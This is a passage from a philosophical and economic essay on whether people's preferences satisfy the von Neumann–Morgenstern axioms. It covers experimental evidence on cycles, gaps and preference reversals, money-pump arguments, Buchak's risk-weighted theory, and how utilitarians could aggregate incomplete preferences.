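The moody person just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with a fixed cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A who makes mistakes in 10% of her choices scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and clearly fails. Regenwetter and colleagues applied models of shifting orderings to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that much of the supposed evidence for cycles was consistent with transitive preferences.

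Experiments that show each pair only once have a simpler problem, because random errors can look like cyclic preferences. Suppose everyone ranks A over B over C and errs independently in 20% of choices. An error only in the choice between A and C produces a cycle in one direction, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. Errors in both of the other choices, but not in that one, produce a cycle in the opposite direction, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%. So 16% of these people would appear to have cyclic preferences even though none of them do, and four-fifths of the apparent cycles would run in the same direction.

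Regenwetter and his co-authors used a model that allows any mixture of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, so a person who constantly changes her mind can fit it. Their results therefore do not show that Tversky's students had stable orderings. A utilitarian would still need to decide which of such a person's orderings to count.

### Prices, choices and frames

Preference reversals are harder to attribute to noise. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared bets with a high chance of a modest prize and bets with a low chance of a large one. In a typical pair, the first bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The second had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher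 selling price on the second. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they chose the likelier win.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected that the psychologists' subjects had too little reason to think carefully, so they paid some of their own subjects according to their decisions. When these paid subjects chose the likelier win, they still priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time. The opposite reversal was much rarer, but it would have been more common if subjects had simply been careless.

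If people are indifferent between a bet and the price they put on it, a reversal implies a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the likely $4 over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the likely $4 at $3.50. Then she ranks the likely $4 above the long shot, the long shot level with $5, $5 above $3.50, and $3.50 level with the likely $4. But choosing and pricing may instead produce different rankings, each of them transitive, perhaps because being asked for a price draws people's attention to the dollar amounts.

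The wording of a problem can also change which option most people choose, even when the task is the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told 152 participants that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these participants, 72% chose the first programme. They told another 155 participants that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although the options were the same.

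Critics replied that "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", and that the description leaves out what happens to the other 400. If participants read it that way, the two versions offered different options, and choosing differently between them was not inconsistent. A replication in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) suggests that this can't be the full explanation.

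### Gaps

Forced choices can't reveal incomplete preferences, so researchers have given people ways to avoid choosing.

One way to test whether people's preferences are complete is to let them postpone a choice. Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, asked students to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a Sony CD player at $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa player at $169, 27% would buy each and 46% would wait. Adding the Aiwa made students more likely to wait, as we would expect if they could not compare the two players. But they might also have wanted to learn more about CD players. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are Preferences Complete?*, used lotteries and charged a small fee for postponing the decision. A person who prefers one lottery or is indifferent between them has no reason to pay, unless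 she expects to learn something about her own tastes in the meantime. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

Researchers also study whether people deliberately randomise. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked participants the same question several times in a row and told them in advance that it would be repeated. A large majority still gave different answers, so forgetfulness does not explain the variation. If a person's preferences are complete and satisfy independence, she never prefers a coin toss between A and B to the option she ranks higher. Someone who strictly prefers the coin toss therefore either lacks a ranking of A and B or violates independence, and we cannot always tell which from these experiments.

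She might also be indifferent between the options. To rule this out, an experimenter can add a few cents to one of them. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer that option, but if her preferences don't rank the two, she may still have no preference.

Nurmi gives a model of how somebody could fail to rank even two options. A voter compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each issue. By three of the five criteria, X is better on most issues. But on each of the three issues, Y is better by most of the criteria. She therefore favours X if she decides criterion by criterion, but Y if she decides issue by issue. Nurmi infers that she has no preference between them. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it helps explain why gaps in someone's preferences might survive careful thought.

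### Do people stand by their violations?

Few of these experiments asked participants what they thought of their own inconsistencies. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck did so with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They tested six rules, including transitivity, independence, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the last rule, someone who picks a lottery from a set of three must pick it again when one of the other two is removed.

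1. Each participant decided, rule by rule, whether to let the rule make a choice for her or to make it herself. Her payment could depend on this decision. The list also contained a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A", to catch people who would agree to anything.
2. She then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier studies because people tended to violate the rules there.
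3. Finally, she saw each conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Participants accepted the genuine rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. But accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule violated it in 30% of the relevant questions, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

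| Rule accepted and then violated | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

Participants who changed anything usually changed their choices, so Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

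This inference is much stronger for transitivity than for independence. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence on 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the reversed rule just as often. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to bring their choices into line with independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people revised their choices because they understood the axiom better, we would expect the high scorers to show this tendency instead. Some of these people may have deferred to a rule because they had been shown it.

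Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the genuine rule than for its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. A follow-up test of irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants online found a smaller effect, with people correcting 21% of their violations of the genuine rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one.

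Bayle and colleagues conclude from this that people who violate independence are rejecting the axiom, which seems too strong. Their comparisons for individual rules use small samples, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. They also suggest that independence may be too complicated for people to see that they have broken it, in which case their violations wouldn't show that they reject it.

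Their conclusion has better support from experiments that give people arguments to consider. Slovic and Tversky (1974) showed people written arguments for and against independence as it applies to Allais's choices, and many continued to violate it. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) got the same result. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that this method and Nielsen and Rehbeck's both involve some "education" or "preaching", and that only a handful of studies have tried either.

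### The same patterns without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate mistakes from preferences in a different way, by looking for the familiar patterns in a task where attitudes to risk could not matter.

Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. For example, a set might have $25 in 90 of the boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, she receives the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

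People usually value such lotteries in what psychologists call the fourfold pattern. They value small chances of gain above their expected value and large ones below it, and they do the opposite with losses. The pattern does not strictly violate independence, since a suitably curved utility function could fit it. But prospect theory explains both this pattern and the Allais choices as the result of people giving distorted weights to probabilities. Oprea found the fourfold pattern in the mirrors too, at about the same strength. He also found apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose money, and the participants who deviated most on mirrors tended to deviate most on lotteries. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, and that welfare analysis should not treat it as a taste.

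Oprea's critics think that participants misunderstood the mirrors. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarises a reanalysis with Banki, Simonsohn and Walatka. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly and still showed the fourfold pattern for lotteries. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25.

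Careless answers alone could produce much of Oprea's result. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, so she will tend to overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50, as the fourfold pattern predicts. She will probably be careless about lotteries too, which would explain the correlation between the two tasks.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates fell sharply as they received feedback. He adds that his critics changed the statistic as well as the sample. Among participants who made no errors, the median valuation of a mirror is close to correct, but the mean still deviates in the direction of the fourfold pattern for every task. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remains.

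Both sides can be right about these numbers. The median participant who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, but those who went wrong tended to err in the same direction, which shifted the mean. For a utilitarian, the median matters more here, because if people can work out what a mirror is worth and still pay less than the expected value for a lottery with a high chance of winning, complexity does not explain away their caution. However, the critics and Oprea are largely arguing over the same data, so testing new participants with better instructions would be a stronger test than another reanalysis.

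### Noise, error and settled preference

A person's conflicting answers may reflect noise, an error or a settled preference. If they reflect noise, her answers scatter around a coherent ranking. Asking her many times would then recover the ranking, and a utilitarian could use it. This works less well for somebody whose ranking keeps shifting, because her most frequent choices may form a cycle.

An error is a systematic departure from what a person would endorse if she saw the problem clearly. Asking her again doesn't help, since she will tend to make the same mistake. Explaining the problem might help, as it seems to have helped many people who violated transitivity. A utilitarian who counted her original answers would be counting answers she would take back.

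A preference is settled if the person keeps it when asked again and after the axiom it violates is explained. Some philosophers defend the Allais choices as rational, and the people who kept to them in Slovic and Tversky's experiment may have agreed. If so, they made no mistake by their own standards, and a utilitarian must either override their preferences or find a way to count preferences that vNM utilities cannot represent.

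Behaviour does not always reveal whether a violation comes from noise, error or a settled preference. Noise can produce more violations in one direction than the other, as it does in the common ratio problem. A person may persist in an error because she did not follow the explanation, or give up a settled preference because an experimenter's rule sounds authoritative. The evidence on transitivity mostly points to noise and error. The evidence on independence is divided, because most people accept the axiom in the abstract, but many of them keep choices that violate it. Gaps in preferences do not fit this classification well. A person who cannot compare two careers has not contradicted herself, and she may still be unable to rank them after repeated questions or a better explanation.

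## Whether rationality requires the axioms

A utilitarian who wants to correct incoherent preferences needs a reason to think something is wrong with them. If a rational person can have gaps in her preferences, or care about risk in ways that independence forbids, there may be nothing to correct. According to the money pump, the best-known argument that rationality requires the axioms, someone who violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.

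### Pumping a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a university dean in 1955 with three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The new recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. She starts with A, and the dean makes three offers:

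1. He will swap A for C if she pays him $20. She prefers C, so she pays.
2. He will swap C for B for another $20. She prefers B, so she pays.
3. He will swap B for A for another $20. She prefers A, so she pays.

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. The argument assumes that she will always give up some money for a contract she prefers, however much she has already paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls this way of combining goods with money controversial.

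A recruit who knew the dean's plan in advance could stop him by reasoning backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A and $60 less. Refusing the second leaves her with C and $20 less, which she prefers. Since she will refuse the second offer, accepting the first gets her C for $20, which she prefers to A. She therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, which ends the pump after one payment for something she wanted.

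Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses again, to swap A for C. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less, and she prefers A even at that price. So she pays at once, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Her first decision ends the encounter, so the argument avoids an earlier repair's assumption that she would still trust her judgement after an irrational choice. If small payments never break the cycle in her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her over $1,000,000.

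Someone with cyclic preferences could avoid losing money by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came she would prefer C to A, and that only the options still open should matter to her. If she rejects this principle, she can keep her cyclic preferences without losing money. But she then has to act against one of those preferences, which makes it harder to see why a utilitarian should count it.

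### Cycles in value itself

Another defence of transitivity appeals to meaning. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" could form cycles, we would not know what it meant to measure length with numbers. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued in the 1990s that "better than", unlike "longer than", might form cycles.

Two years of pain seem worse than one year of agony if the pain is only very slightly milder. Four years of pain that is slightly milder again seem worse still. If we keep doubling the duration and slightly reducing the intensity, we eventually reach a mild headache that lasts for an enormous length of time. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache must be worse than the year of agony, but many people judge that the agony is worse.

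Temkin explains this by arguing that what matters in a comparison can depend on the options being compared. For example, duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity, but no headache, however long, is as bad as agony. If he is right, an outcome does not have a fixed amount of goodness that stays the same in every comparison.

Warren Quinn described a similar case involving one person's preferences. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each increase adds a negligible amount of pain, so he always prefers to go on. By the highest setting he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

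One objection to the headache argument is that it involves very large numbers, and Broome warns against trusting intuitions about these. If each step reduces the pain by a tenth and doubles its duration, it takes 44 steps to reach 1% of the original intensity, and one year becomes about 18 trillion years. If the duration grows by only a quarter at each step, the headache lasts about 18,000 years, but it is then less obvious that every step makes things worse.

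A defender of transitivity can also say that one of the steps must fail, even if nobody can tell which. At that step, a barely noticeable relief would outweigh a doubling of the time spent in pain. This is a drawback, but it still seems easier to accept than a cycle in value, given how poorly people can imagine the last few comparisons.

### Gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar. Suppose that someone has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, even though she prefers A+ to A. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small improvements. As in the experiments that add a few cents to one option, it shows that her lack of preference between A and B is a gap and not a tie.

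In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used this test to identify incommensurable options, where neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. On his view, reason does not settle the choice between a career in law and one in music, so a person makes no mistake whichever she picks. Raz also thought that refusing some comparisons is part of valuing things properly. He argued that people willing to weigh friendship against money are not capable of real friendship.

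Ruth Chang argues that many such options are comparable after all. Mozart was a greater artist than some very bad sculptor. Suppose the sculptor improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. No small improvement seems to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. Yet neither seems greater, nor do they seem equal, because a slightly better Michelangelo would still not be greater than Mozart. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Like the headache argument, hers relies on small steps, and a critic could again say that one of them fails without our noticing. Broome instead holds that it is vague which option is better in these cases.

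Raz's and Chang's views raise the same problem for aggregation. If two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so completeness fails whether or not we call them comparable. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

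A person with gaps can also lose money. If she swaps A+ for B and then B for A, she has lost a dollar without acting against any preference. But nothing forces her to make either swap, so Gustafsson builds a stricter pump. She starts with the egg, and a dealer makes each of these offers only if she refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
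4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Suppose these small payments never give her a preference between the egg and the album, so she might choose either at the fourth offer. If she refuses the third offer, she risks paying $1 for an album she could have had for free, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the free album. If she is cautious, she will therefore accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg for $2 and the free album, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she risks paying $2 for the egg, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the egg for $1. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free.

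Thornley blocks both pumps with the policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, and won't pay for the album after refusing it for free. She can therefore refuse the first offer without risk. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a formal rule for choosing between plans, and proves that it protects agents with preference gaps from such losses even when chance events affect the outcome. Both were writing about designing artificial agents, but the rule would work for people too.

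Gustafsson considers a similar approach and objects that past options are irrelevant. By the fourth offer, the free album is gone, the person has no preference between the two remaining options, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in choosing either. This objection seems too weak, because if either choice is rational, she may use any rule to decide between them, including one that protects her from loss. Unlike the recruit who resolves to refuse every contract, she never has to act against a preference.

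A commenter on Petersen's post objected that an agent following such a rule makes an arbitrary choice at the start and afterwards acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it had no preference for hay when it started. A utilitarian who inferred the mule's utilities from its path would mistake an arbitrary choice for a preference.

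One can reject completeness without accepting cycles. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, but only the weaker condition that no chain of preferences and ties leads back to its starting point if it contains a strict preference. Preferences that meet this condition are compatible with at least one ordering. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, but he does assume it in his arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the form of independence that the vNM theorem needs.

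Gaps also make independence harder to defend. Lederman imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades would bring her one apple and one orange on average, which seems a good reason to accept it. But whichever way the coin lands, she will have a bundle she does not prefer to her present one.

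According to Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, someone should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps of this kind, and he explores a theory that gives up independence. There is some reason to give up his principle instead, because if the consumer accepted a hundred such tosses, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges.

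### Caring about the spread of outcomes

Lara Buchak gives a different reason to reject independence, which applies even to people without gaps. Suppose a woman values each extra day with her sister as much as the one before. She prefers four guaranteed days to a coin toss between ten days and none, although the toss offers five days on average. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by assigning less utility to later days than to earlier ones. Buchak would say that the woman may value the days equally and also care about how badly things could turn out.

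Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak thinks maximising expected utility is one rational way to choose, but not the only one. She objects to what she calls global neutrality, the assumption that an improvement in one possible state of the world adds the same value whatever would happen in the others. Her theory lets a person give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes, or to the better ones. Briggs (2015) emphasises in *Risk and Rationality* that Buchak intends this as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people actually choose.

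A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin supports Buchak's view, and *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) cites it as motivation for theories like hers. Suppose someone would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If diminishing utility alone explains this, her last $100 must matter more to her than the next $110. The value of an extra dollar must then fall by at least one-eleventh each time she becomes $210 richer. Once she was $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth before. Few people who refuse the small bet value money that way, so something else must explain their caution.

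The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns sequences of choices. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She has a ticket that lets her roll a die. If she rolls a five or a six, she gets nothing. Otherwise she tosses a coin for $3 million. A dealer offers to go away if she pays him $100. If she refuses and then rolls four or less, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

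She knows that she would accept, because the million would then be certain. Refusing to pay therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and she would rather pay $100 to keep the one-in-three chance of $3 million. But she could have kept that chance for free by refusing both offers.

Buchak considers two ways for such a person to plan. The person could choose the best plan at the start and stick to it, which would mean turning down the million when the dealer offered it. Gustafsson's objection to the resolute recruit applies here too. Or, foreseeing that she would take the million, she could pay the $100 to prevent it, as people pay to protect themselves from temptation. She would then be paying because she cannot control her later choices, and Gustafsson would answer that her preferences are the reason she cannot.

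If the woman with the sister evaluates long plans as a whole, her caution may also make little difference to what she does. Suppose she faces a hundred separate choices between four days for certain and a coin toss for ten. If she always takes the toss, she has a 98% chance of getting at least as many days as she would by always taking the certain four. Someone who considered all these choices together would probably take the gambles, as expected utility theory recommends.

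The Allais choices raise a related difficulty for Buchak's theory, which applies to outcomes that include everything a person cares about. A sure $2,400 isn't a sure outcome in this sense, because the rest of the person's life remains uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that once outcomes are this broad, it is hard to recover the usual Allais preferences from the theory, and that both replies in Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) have problems. If they are right, defending the Allais choices may require another theory, but it does not follow that those choices are irrational.

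Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump. Suppose someone would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar. She would then pay the same fixed amount to remove a risk of death whether it was one in a million, one in a trillion, or smaller still. But each payment does remove a risk, so she is not paying for what she could have had for free.

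### Redescribing the outcomes

Broome pointed out that a finer description of the outcomes can remove some violations. If someone gambles in the first Allais choice and wins nothing, she has passed up a sure $2,400 and may regret it bitterly. If she wins nothing in the second choice, she had no sure money to pass up. These could count as different outcomes with different utilities. Suppose that her utility for money equals the number of dollars, and that r is her utility for getting nothing with regret. She takes the sure $2,400 if

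2,400 > 0.33·2,500 + 0.66·2,400 + 0.01·r,

which is true whenever r is below −900. In the second choice, she takes the 33% chance of $2,500 because its expected utility is 825, compared with 816 for the 34% chance of $2,400. Her choices therefore satisfy the axioms as long as the regret is worse for her than losing $900.

Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can also capture the preferences that Buchak describes. Buchak denies this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Their disagreement matters for aggregation because a utilitarian could add up everyone's vNM utilities if some acceptable description of the outcomes made everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms.

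Without limits on redescription, however, no pattern of choice would violate the axioms. The woman with the ornament boxes could say that having A when she might have had B is a different outcome from having A when she might have had C. If she did the same for the other boxes, her three preferences would concern six different outcomes and form no cycle.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. If Maurice can rationally care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a separate outcome, and his preferences are not cyclic. The woman with the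 ornament boxes has no comparable reason to care which box she turned down.

Gustafsson adopts a similar rule and uses it against people who say they simply dislike being money-pumped. He argues that by the time they could act on this dislike, the option they lost is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to care about it. Regret is harder to dismiss, because it is an unpleasant experience as well as a fact about the past. So we must decide what someone may reasonably care about before we can decide whether her preferences are coherent.

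Redescription also complicates Harsanyi's theorem, which requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes. If one outcome is getting nothing and regretting having gambled, these preferences must rank a lottery that produces this outcome for certain, even though such a lottery would involve no gamble to regret.

### What follows for aggregation

Money-pump arguments apply to anyone who makes choices, including a planner who chooses for society. They do not apply directly to betterness relations, because being better for someone is not a disposition to choose and nobody can exploit it. A utilitarian who follows Broome in basing the sum on people's good therefore needs other arguments for the axioms.

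If cycles are irrational, a utilitarian has a reason to correct them, but the money pump doesn't show which preference she should drop. If Temkin and Rachels are right, correction might not help. A person with full information and perfect judgement could still rank the agony, the headache and the pains between them in a cycle, because the values of those pains would themselves form a cycle. No total could represent such a ranking, even for one person.

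If rationality permits gaps in preferences, a planner who gives the egg and the album each a single number adds a comparison that their owner has not made. If Gustafsson is right that rationality forbids gaps, the owner should have some ranking, but she could satisfy completeness by ranking the egg first, the album first, or the two equally. The planner would still need a reason to choose one of these rankings for her.

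If Buchak is right about independence, Harsanyi's first premise is false of some perfectly rational people, and a utilitarian cannot call their refusal to gamble an error. If she is wrong, their refusal may be irrational, but others would need a further argument to justify overriding it. Someone who turns down a good bet for a confused reason could still object if a planner placed it with her money.

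## Aggregating incomplete or cyclic preferences

No single utility function fits a person who cannot compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album, because any function would rank one above the other or rank them equally. Economists therefore use several functions for her. One might give the egg a score of 10 and the album 4, and another might give the egg 4 and the album 10. She ranks one option at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on every function. The egg scores higher on the first function and the album scores higher on the second, so she leaves them unranked. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its score slightly on both functions, but the album still scores higher on the second, so they remain unranked.

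A set of functions that works in this way is called a multi-utility representation. When the options are lotteries, each function ranks them by expected utility. Shapley and Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed that preferences have such a representation exactly when they satisfy the vNM axioms other than completeness, with continuity slightly strengthened. Preferences with gaps of this kind are therefore still transitive and satisfy independence.

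### Adding up sets of utilities

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended Harsanyi's theorem to people and societies with gaps. They assume Pareto preference, which is the first half of strong Pareto: if everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does society. Given a technical closure condition, every function in society's set then has the form

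W = b₁·u₁ + … + bₙ·uₙ + c,

where no weight is negative and each uᵢ comes from person i's set. If everyone has just one function, and society does too, this is Harsanyi's sum.

Suppose Carol and David have inherited a house and must decide whether to sell it. Carol would gain 3 from selling. David could use the money, but he grew up in the house and cannot compare the two considerations. On one of his functions selling is better by 1, on another it is worse by 4, and the others fall in between. With equal weights, the total gain from selling ranges from 3 + 1 = 4 down to 3 − 4 = −1. Some totals are positive and others are negative, so society cannot rank the two options. If Carol would gain 5 instead, the totals range from 6 down to 1. They are all positive, so society prefers to sell, although David still cannot rank the options.

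The phrase "equal weights" is ambiguous here because the unit of a vNM utility function is arbitrary, and each of David's functions has its own unit. If we halve the function on which he loses, his preferences stay the same but his loss becomes 2. With Carol's original gain of 3, the totals now range from 1 to 4, so society prefers to sell. For each of David's functions, a planner therefore has to decide how his gains compare with Carol's. She would have to decide this only once if his preferences had no gaps.

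Gaps also accumulate in large populations. Suppose 1,000 people cannot compare two sites for a hospital, and each person's functions range from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1. If society uses every combination of these functions, the totals range from 1,000 to −1,000. Other people would need to gain more than 1,000 between them before society could rank the sites. There is no reason to expect the gaps to cancel as independent random errors mostly would, because a gap need not scatter around a hidden true value. Random errors of plus or minus 1 would leave a total within about 60 of zero 95% of the time.

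The theorem allows society to use only some of the combinations. A planner could keep only the function on which David gains, and so rank selling above keeping with a total of 4. Social preferences can therefore be complete even if everyone's own preferences have gaps. The reverse is also possible. Suppose Carol's and David's preferences are both complete, and that selling the house means Carol gains 3 and David definitely loses 4. Keeping the house is better with equal weights, but selling is better with weights of 0.7 for Carol and 0.3 for David, since 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9. A planner who was unsure how to compare the two people could include both sums and leave the options unranked. This seems a good way to represent doubt about comparisons between people, which is impossible with Harsanyi's single set of weights.

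Other uses of this freedom are harder to defend, because the weights may depend on which of David's functions society is using. Danan and colleagues give an example in which society has two functions. Applied to the house, one would give weight 3/4 to Carol and 1/4 to the function on which David gains, totaling 2.5. The other would give 1/4 to Carol and 3/4 to the function on which he loses, totaling −2.25. This satisfies Pareto preference, but David's weight relative to Carol's is nine times as large in the second sum as in the first. Sen made a similar complaint about Harsanyi's theorem, which allows a person's weight to depend on what she wants. Adding a condition that links society's rankings across different sets of preferences makes the weights independent of the utilities, but it also forces society to use every combination of functions. Danan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker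 condition would be enough.

The closure condition is roughly that any function that weighted sums approach is itself a weighted sum. It always holds if each person can be represented by a finite number of functions, as David can by two. It can fail when someone's set of functions has a curved edge, as a disc does. Society may then have a utility function that weighted sums approach as the weights grow without limit, but never reach.

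Pareto indifference is much weaker than Pareto preference here, because people with gaps in their preferences are less often indifferent. Pareto indifference allows society to use two of David's functions at once, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. Subtracting the function on which he loses 4 adds 4 to the total for selling, so his possible loss would count in favour of selling.

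### When society may fill a gap

Now suppose that Carol can't compare the options either and has the same set of functions as David. Pareto preference doesn't apply, so a planner could use only the function on which selling is better. Society would then rank selling above keeping, although neither owner does.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out with a condition they call Pareto*, under which society doesn't rank one lottery at least as high as another if nobody does. Between selling and keeping, neither Carol nor David ranks either option at least as high as the other, so society must leave the pair unranked.

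Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes that every function of every person ranks in the same strict order. They prove that Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every combination of functions, one from each person, some social function is a weighted sum of that combination. Pareto preference requires the converse, that every social function is a weighted sum of some such combination. If everyone has the same set of functions, the two principles together imply that society has that set too, up to the choice of zero and unit for each function.

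Pareto* can give great influence to a single function. Suppose Carol would gain 0.01 from selling, and David's functions range from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 400. Carol prefers to sell and David cannot compare the options, so nobody ranks keeping at least as high as selling. Society therefore can't rank it that high either, even though almost all of David's functions count heavily in favour of keeping. The planner could reasonably ignore his most extreme functions here, but she would need a principle for deciding which functions are too extreme, and David's preferences do not provide one.

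### Gaps without continuity

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity as well. One of their examples is a person who cares about fame, love and money. Her utility for a bundle of these goods is a list of three numbers:

(2/3·fame + 1/3·love, 1/3·fame + 2/3·love, money).

She prefers one bundle to another if its first two numbers are both at least as high and at least one is higher. Money only breaks ties between bundles that match on both. A unit of fame gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) and a unit of love gives (1/3, 2/3, 0), so she cannot compare them. But she prefers two units of fame, which give (4/3, 2/3, 0), to one unit of love.

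Her attitude to money violates continuity. She prefers any chance of fame, however small, to any sum of money, but she prefers the money to no chance of fame. No probability of fame would make her indifferent between that chance and the money.

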